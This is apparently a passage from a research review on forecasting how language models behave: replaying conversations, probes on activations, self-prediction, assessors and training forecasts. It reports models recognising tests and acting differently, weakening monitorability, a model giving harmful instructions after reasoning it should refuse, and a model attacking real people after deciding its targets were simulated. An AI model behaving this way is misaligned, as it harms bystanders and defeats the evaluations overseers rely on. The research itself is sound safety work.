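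Their worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If the test had reproduced the live service perfectly, this would have given the real rates, but most of the largest errors remained. The errors therefore came mainly from a difference between the test system and the live one rather than a change in what people asked. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

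The inputs to match include more than the user's words, because an AI agent may also read files, run programs and get results from websites, and its next action depends on those results. Developers can't let an untested model act on live systems, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools in coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. They then showed a third model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitating model the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

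Outsiders usually have no access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the older WildChat prompts instead, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but their estimates were still accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. Replaying conversations cannot, however, forecast failures too rare to appear in the test, as Jones and colleagues try to do with their line. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear when a developer replays one million.

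### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it infers that someone is testing it. Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million in a test and one in a thousand in ordinary use. A line fitted to the test scores might describe behaviour in tests well but be useless for forecasting deployment, and more test prompts would not correct the error. Jones and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this error because a language model wrote both the test prompts and the deployment prompts.

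Current models recognise many tests easily. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It classified replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, which is another reason to use replayed conversations for testing.

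GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated. This happened in 1.2% of the transcripts from one group of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and in 26.8% of those from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Evidence of this kind may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model, for example by reading its reasoning, are weakening.

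A model can recognise that it is being tested without acting on that recognition. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and, in 43% of them, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Forecasters cannot correct for the effect without such an estimate.

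Models also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulated one. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

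## What a model's internal state and its own forecasts reveal before it answers

The activations from a model's first forward pass over a prompt, before it writes anything, are sometimes enough to predict a property of the whole reply. A forecast of how often the model will fail in deployment isn't enough to predict whether it will fail on a particular prompt.

Three claims about such predictions are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the activations contain information about the reply that an outside program can extract. The second is that the model uses this information to produce the reply. The third is that the model can report this information in words when asked.

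### How a probe makes a forecast

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on many prompts and saved its activations at the last token of each prompt, after the 18th of its 32 layers. They then let the model reply and labelled each prompt with the outcome, such as "refused" or "complied". Training adjusted how much weight the probe gave each activation when predicting the label, and left the language model unchanged. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough.

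*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses an even simpler probe for yes-or-no questions. It takes the average activations of prompts that led to "yes", subtracts the average for "no", and scores each new prompt by how closely its activations point in the resulting direction.

The activations don't always contain enough information for a reliable forecast, so a probe also needs a rule for when to abstain, which conformal prediction can provide. Suppose a developer sets aside 99 prompts that weren't used in training and records the probability the probe gave to each prompt's actual outcome. The tenth-lowest probability is 0.3. For a new prompt, the developer lists every outcome to which the probe gives at least 0.3. If the new prompt comes from the same population, the probability the probe gives to its true outcome is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. It has a 10% chance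 of being among the lowest ten, so the list includes the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

If the probe gives refusal a probability of 0.85 and compliance 0.15, the list contains only refusal, and the developer can act on the forecast. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the list contains both outcomes, so the probe makes no forecast and the developer has to let the model write its reply.

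This guarantee applies to the lists for all prompts together, including those on which the probe abstains. In their experiments, Ashok and May used a slightly different rule, which picks the lowest threshold at which the probe is right on at least 90% of the set-aside prompts it answers. For example, if the probe answered 500 of 1,000 prompts with 86% accuracy at a threshold of 0.7, and 400 with 90% accuracy at 0.8, the rule would pick 0.8 and the probe would abstain on 60% of prompts. The proof doesn't apply exactly to this rule, and accuracy on new prompts can fall below the target.

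### What the prompt alone predicts

| What the probe predicted | Share of prompts it answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would refuse a request (malicious and harmless requests) | 83% | over 90% |
| Whether it would decline to answer a question (two sets, some questions unanswerable) | 44% and 15% | over 90% |
| Which option it would choose after a chain of thought (eight multiple-choice sets) | 37% on average | about 90% |
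| Whether its reply would follow a required data format (three sets) | over 8% on two sets, none on the third | at least 84% |

Probes were least useful for predicting how confident the model would be in its reply, and typically answered only about 4% of those prompts.

Ashok and May also used probes to save computation on 27 text classification datasets. When the probe was confident, they took its forecast as the answer, and otherwise they let the model write its chain of thought. This cut forward passes by 65% on average, though by less than 5% on one dataset. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. On average it rose slightly, because the model was often wrong on the questions where the probe mispredicted its answer. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, an early-warning system built on the probes reduced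 successful jailbreaks by 91%.

The probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. This is unsurprising because correctness depends on facts outside the model, and if the model's internal state contained enough information to identify the error, the model would probably have given a different answer. The probes were also less accurate on longer replies, but the correlation was weak (−0.06).

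A probe on the prompt, like any shortcut of fixed depth, probably can't replace a long chain of thought on problems that need many successive steps. For those problems, a probe has to keep taking readings while the model reasons.

### Reading an unfinished chain of thought

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Extra training in mathematics and science had weakened these models' safety training, so they often complied with harmful requests. The researchers cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and had the model reply from there. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict whether the reply would be safe.

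Predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of "safe" forecasts that are correct with the share of safe replies that are correctly forecast, up to a maximum of 100. For one model with 7 billion weights, the probe scored 69 on complete chains of thought, a language model that read the text scored 52, and random guessing scored 27. In a smaller test, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of graduate students. The text can be misleading, as in one case where the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave the instructions anyway.

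The probe's score rose steadily from about 50 before the reasoning began to 75–80 at the end. Probes trained only on complete chains of reasoning worked better on incomplete chains than probes trained for early prediction, which suggests that the outcome is often fixed early. But Chan and colleagues studied only refusals, in models that had received no further safety training, and the probe's advantage was much smaller for one of the other models (58 against 52).

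### When the answer settles

How early you can predict a reasoning model's answer depends heavily on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The researchers applied a probe to the model's activations, interrupted the model to make it answer at once, and had a separate language model read the text so far. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the interruptions predicted the answer well from the start, long before it could be predicted from the text. On difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. This fits Kurtulush's finding that a chain of thought hardly improves accuracy on mostly factual questions.

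A probe that read only one token's activations did little better than chance at predicting the model's final answer, so the researchers used one that combines the activations of all tokens so far. In 215 of 522 reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for MMLU questions, this probe assigned at least 90% confidence to the final answer from beginning to end. Stopping the model as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

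In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) interrupted three reasoning models after every sentence and recorded how confident each model was in an immediate answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for the smaller GPT-OSS model, depending on the test. The researchers left out every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, so these were not just easy recall questions.

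Scalena and colleagues also altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning about competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the jump and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61%. They conclude that the later text has little to no effect on the answer, but changing half of the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs.

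In other tasks, the answer does not appear early. In one task from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), the model counts digits and says whether the total is odd or even. Probes predicted its answer about half the time, which is chance level, until the model had counted the last digit, and more than 90% of the time after that. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small models after their first step on school mathematics problems. Of the problems the models solved when allowed to finish, they could answer fewer than 5% correctly at that point. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose between acting and abstaining. A probe predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but was nearly perfect at the end.

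A probe may also detect the next word rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a model puzzles with several candidate answers and read its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97% of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer was still unreadable sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but one token before, the probe was right 86% of the time.

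Han and colleagues found the reverse in a different model answering MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next candidate. They can't say why, because the model, the task and the kind of probe all changed at once. Anyone who claims that a model's final answer is already fixed should therefore check that the probe isn't just detecting the next few words.

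### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model wrote any reasoning. When they shifted the activations along the direction associated with that decision, the behaviour reversed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice. The higher figures are good evidence that the model uses information along that direction. At 7%, most decisions stayed the same, so a direction that predicts a decision doesn't necessarily control it.

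Activations can also contain the relevant facts without showing how they are connected. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of unexpected behaviours. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30.

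A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. It did no better with three tools that describe a model's activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

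### Information that a model cannot report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a probe could detect inside a model with what the model could report. They gave the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to its activations on one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence.

Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When the disturbance came a few layers later, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time. A probe can therefore read information from a model before the model has been trained to use it.

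### Asking a model to forecast its own reply

If a model has special access to information about its own replies, it should predict them better than an equally well-informed outsider. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be, without letting them use a chain of thought. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The researchers also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new tasks.

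Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. When the researchers retrained GPT-4o to imitate another model's replies, its forecasts matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%), although the retraining data contained no questions about its own behaviour.

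Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount", the earlier layers might produce "Fuji" and the later ones pick out its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Writing such a reply takes many forward passes, and the forecast had to come from the first. It would also mean that forecasting a one-word reply takes about as much computation as giving it. The researchers acknowledge that one could simply run the model instead.

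The advantage also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether Llama would change its answer under influences such as the follow-up "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage.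 However, they did not train the models to predict themselves, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary. Song and colleagues' result therefore offers another explanation for the measurements in *Looking Inward* but does not contradict them.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than that of other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. But it doesn't regard these results as evidence that models are aware of how they process information.

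More recent experiments still disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But those other models all came from different families, so their explanations may have helped less because the models were less similar to the one being predicted. Karvonen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-weight models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Both improved, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did. This doesn't rule out privileged access in larger models, because these two are small and Binder and colleagues had found almost no self-prediction advantage in GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested.

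*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models failed this test in the tasks it studied, because a simple probe on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched the models' own reports. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

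### Asking a model about its general tendencies

Developers usually want to know how a model behaves across many situations, for example how often it will lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict such rates in nine behavioural tests. Each test covers many conditions, such as different school subjects, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across those conditions. A perfect forecast would score 1, and an uninformative one about 0.

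| Forecast of a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |

The models' forecasts also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not clearly better. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models forecasting their own behaviour mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general. They suggest that the forward pass on a single prompt contains the model's reaction to that prompt, but not how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations.

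The forecasts were also biased. When a high rate would be harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject, which was false.

Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow forecasts, but it also changed that behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the models behaved before the training. The average measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than any of the self-reports did, with a correlation of 0.53, and without asking the model anything.

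## How outside observers predict a model from its record and its explanations

Many predictors rely on records of past behaviour, as the best one in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison did. These predictors don't run the model on the new prompt or read its activations, so they work even for commercial models whose weights are secret.

### Assessors

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates how likely a given model is to succeed at a given task. To build one, researchers run the model on thousands of tasks with known answers and mark each reply right or wrong. They describe each task as a list of numbers and train the assessor to turn those numbers into a probability of success. The assessor can then make a forecast for a new task from its description alone, without running the model. A company could use the forecast to send a difficult question straight to a stronger model or a person.

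An assessor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the model succeeds. For example, the model should succeed at 80% of the tasks that the assessor gives an 80% probability. An assessor discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to tasks where the model succeeds than to tasks where the model fails. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

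Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table compares three assessors. The calibration error is the average gap between each forecast and the actual success rate on the questions given that forecast.

| Assessor | Forecasts | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% for five questions (four right) and 40% for the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
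| C | 99% for the six right answers and 90% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Assessor A is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing which questions to trust the model with. Assessor C ranks the questions perfectly, but the model fails every question to which C gives a 90% chance of success. The Brier score penalises both faults, so B gets the best score.

### Scales of difficulty and ability

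Whether an assessor works on unfamiliar tasks depends largely on how the tasks are described. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

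Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". In the Sally–Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. The test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number measures how hard it is to guess the right answer.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following written rubrics. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

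To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, the ability on knowledge of natural sciences was 4.3, and the average accuracy on the questions used for that curve was 62%. Repeating the hardest of those questions many times would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

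The 18 abilities together form the model's ability profile. If a model's quantitative reasoning ability is 2 and a task demands 4, the model will probably fail, however high its other abilities are. The profile therefore also suggests why the model would fail.

To make numerical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many simple decision trees, on the 18 ratings and the guessing number. They trained one for each of 15 models and compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One used averaged word vectors, and the other was a retrained language model with 8 billion weights. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

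| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Retrained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

When the researchers held out whole benchmarks, the AUROC of the ratings-based assessor fell to 0.75, and the AUROCs of the other two fell much further. Once the ratings existed, training the ratings-based assessor took four seconds per model, while training the language model took 300 hours on a GPU.

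These figures come from the preprint. The study appeared in Nature in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right, and Zhou and colleagues say they had too few very hard questions to challenge such models. Assessing the much stronger models of late 2026 would require harder questions.

### How many tasks a user can safely accept

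A user who can tolerate one wrong answer in 20 needs to know how many questions they can give the model without exceeding that limit. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) measure this in *PredictaBoard*. They accept every question whose forecast chance of a correct answer is above some threshold, and lower the threshold as far as they can while keeping the model's error rate on accepted questions within the limit. The score is the share of questions accepted.

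In the ten-question example, suppose the user tolerates 20% errors. Assessor A gives every question the same forecast, so the user must accept all ten or none, and accepts none because 40% of the answers are wrong. With B, the user can accept the five questions rated 80%, one of which the model gets wrong. With C, the user can accept six. C's poor calibration doesn't lower its score, because the score depends only on how the assessor ranks the questions. If the limit is 10%, the user can accept none with B but still six with C.

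Pacchiardi and colleagues score each model together with its assessor, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. They tested 41 models on a large set of exam questions, pairing each model with 12 simple assessors based on the text of the question. Most assessors ranked the questions only slightly better than chance, and a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. The best pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions with a 20% error limit, but a far smaller share at 10%. With limits stricter than 5%, every assessor accepted almost none. Results were worse on a second benchmark that the assessors had not seen in training.

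Zhou and colleagues' text-based assessors did better on familiar tasks, probably in part because the questions came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. An assessor can rank many of these questions correctly just by identifying which benchmark each came from, but within a single exam it has to distinguish between similar questions.

### Forecasts for agents

Forecasting is more valuable for agents, because one attempt at a task can take hours. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put the cost of running an average agent through one popular set of programming tasks at $350 to $500. They adapted item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Their formula is

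probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(m + s − d))

where m is the ability of the language model, s is the ability of its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions), and d is the difficulty of the task. If m = 1.5, s = 0.5 and d = 1, the probability is 73%. Past results give m and s, even for a model and a scaffold that nobody has yet combined. For a new task, the researchers predict d from its description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution.

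On all four coding benchmarks, this method predicted success on new tasks better than the agent's average success rate did. Because it needs each task's solution, it suits people who design benchmarks but not someone who wants an agent to fix a new bug.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show that AUROC can make forecasts of agents' success on tasks look better than they are. They collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, because most successful attempts come from the better agents. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

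They therefore measured how well their predictor ranked the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty. The predictor had a language model reason about each task description, then measured the uncertainty in five other models' predictions of each successive token of that reasoning. Combined with other features of the task, these measurements gave a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.40 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for unfamiliar benchmarks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. By their estimate, the predictor used 1/25 of the tokens needed to run ten attempts at each task. Its rankings are useful for sorting candidate tasks, but too weak for deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular one.

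Some developers instead watch an agent while it works and try to predict whether it will fail. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that used only fixed properties of the tasks reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new programming tasks before any run began, which is within the range reported for systems that watch the agent closely. But such a predictor makes the same forecast for every attempt at a task, so it can't distinguish the attempts that succeed from those that fail. A high score therefore doesn't show that a monitor has detected anything going wrong during a run.

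### Dennett's three stances

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. In the design stance, we assume that the system will do what it is designed to do. We can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as an agent with beliefs and desires and ask what it would be rational for it to do. A chess player expects a computer to protect its queen because the computer "wants" to win. Dennett thinks this stance is justified because its predictions work, so we don't need to settle first whether the computer has a mind.

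Recomputing a reply from the weights is close to the physical stance. An ability profile is closer to the design stance, since it describes the model as a device that works up to a certain level of difficulty, although that level comes from the model's record rather than a blueprint. An assessor based on word vectors doesn't need any of the three stances, because it relies only on similar questions having similar results.

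People often take the intentional stance towards chatbots, and it can mislead them. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecasting game by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed. They also cite a study by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people who have seen some of a model's earlier answers overestimate how well it will do, especially with larger models when the stakes are high. If a person can solve a hard equation, we can safely assume they can also add, but this inference is less reliable for a language model.

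### Predicting from a model's explanations

A model's explanation of one answer might help an observer predict its answer to a similar question. Researchers test this with a method called counterfactual simulatability. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicts how the model will answer the changed version. Observers make these predictions with and without the model's explanation, and the explanation is useful if it makes the predictions more accurate.

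Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Some alterations replaced a word, for example turning "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. The participants were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference, about 14 predictions out of 700, could be chance. But the participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale when they saw explanations. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new answer.

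Language models acting as observers gained more accuracy than people did. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from guessing more often, because these observers first judged whether the new answer could be inferred.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most describe a person, such as a heart patient, and the changed question alters one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five other models made the predictions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

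(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points.

Most of this benefit remains when a different model writes the explanation. For the best GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations written by other companies' models that had given the same answer. A plausible reason for an answer helps an observer even when the model that wrote it has no access to the activations of the model being predicted.

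For 5% to 15% of the pairs, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. An observer would expect it to drive on again when the sexes were reversed, but GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. The intentional stance failed here because the model did not follow its stated principle.

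Some errors are unavoidable because models give varying answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored only 78%. The model's explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects more broadly that a model's explanation may be coherent without reflecting the true causes of its answer, and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations. This matters less if the goal is only better prediction, since an explanation can be useful without describing the model's internal calculation.

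A capable observer can often predict a model's behaviour well without any explanation. In a test by Karvonen and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the effects of prompt edits from the transcript alone, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.82. Arbitrary edits would be harder to predict, because the test left out edits with a moderate effect and filtered out behaviours that seemed to change for no clear reason, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah.

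Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits, but misled strong observers because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Small changes of wording

Assessors and human observers both rely on a model treating similar prompts similarly, which older models often failed to do. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which changing only a prompt's format changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat's score varied by 45 points between the best and worst wording. An assessor that describes a task only by its meaning would make the same forecast for every version of the prompt.

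Recent results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) tested four models on 262 reworded prompts about what to deal with first. Two judges had checked that each rewording kept the original meaning. Rewording did not reliably change how often any of the models showed the behaviour under study. This is reassuring for forecasts of a rate, but individual answers can change in opposite directions while the average stays stable.

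*When Stability Fails* (2026) found much larger effects when models chose 20 genes from the same experimental data. Two similarly worded prompts produced nearly identical lists from some models and almost completely different lists from others. Each prompt could give very stable results when repeated, so a tester who repeated only one of them would have missed the problem.

An observer can reduce this risk by including several wordings of each task in the record. The assessor can then forecast the average result across wordings, and the spread shows how far any single reply may differ from that average.

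### The case for studying behaviour first

Starting with a model's behaviour is practical because users care about what a model does, and a record of behaviour measures this directly. An assessor can also work on models with completely different architectures, while a method that reads activations needs access to the weights and often has to be rebuilt for each model.

Internal measurements also don't always improve a forecast. The activation-reading tools in Karvonen and colleagues' test helped none of the three observers, and one tool reduced Gemini's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.65. A new method of reading a model's internals should therefore have to beat a forecast made from behaviour alone.

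The main objection is that observers can't use a record to predict a kind of behaviour it doesn't contain. If a model misbehaves only when it infers that the year is 2032, as in Hilton's example, an assessor trained on ordinary conversations has no examples of the misbehaviour to learn from. Extrapolating to rarer failures doesn't solve this, because that method needs some prompts that come at least slightly close to causing the failure.

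An observer who takes the intentional stance could in principle do better. If we know that an employee is stealing small sums to pay a debt, we may foresee a larger theft even if the employee has never committed one. But the observer must know the motive, and a model that hides a behaviour may not reveal its motive in its explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues note that tools for reading a model's internal activations have clearly helped auditors when researchers deliberately trained the model to hide something. One such model was trained to keep a word secret, and auditors could find the word by looking for concepts that were active inside the model but absent from the conversation. But such narrow training tends to leave unusually visible traces, so the same tools may miss behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

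## Predicting the result of a training run

Before a training run, there are no final weights, activations or past answers to examine. Developers therefore use smaller runs to forecast the result and decide whether the full run is worth its cost. These forecasts cover averages over a large test set, not the reply to a particular prompt.

Predicting the result exactly would require repeating the whole run. Training starts from random weights, feeds the model batches of text in random order, and adjusts every weight slightly after each batch. The repeated run would need the same random seed, the same text in the same order and the same rounding in every addition, because each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones.

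The copy would also take as much computation as the original. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that uses 23.4 billion weights for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for a forward pass, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, enough to write about 140 billion replies of 500 tokens.

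### How a scaling law works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its average error, called the loss, on text held back from training. For each token in that text, they calculate −ln of the probability the model gave it. The loss is the average of these numbers. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another, the loss over the two is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or 1.39. Perplexity is e^loss, which here is 4, the same as for a model choosing between four equally likely tokens.

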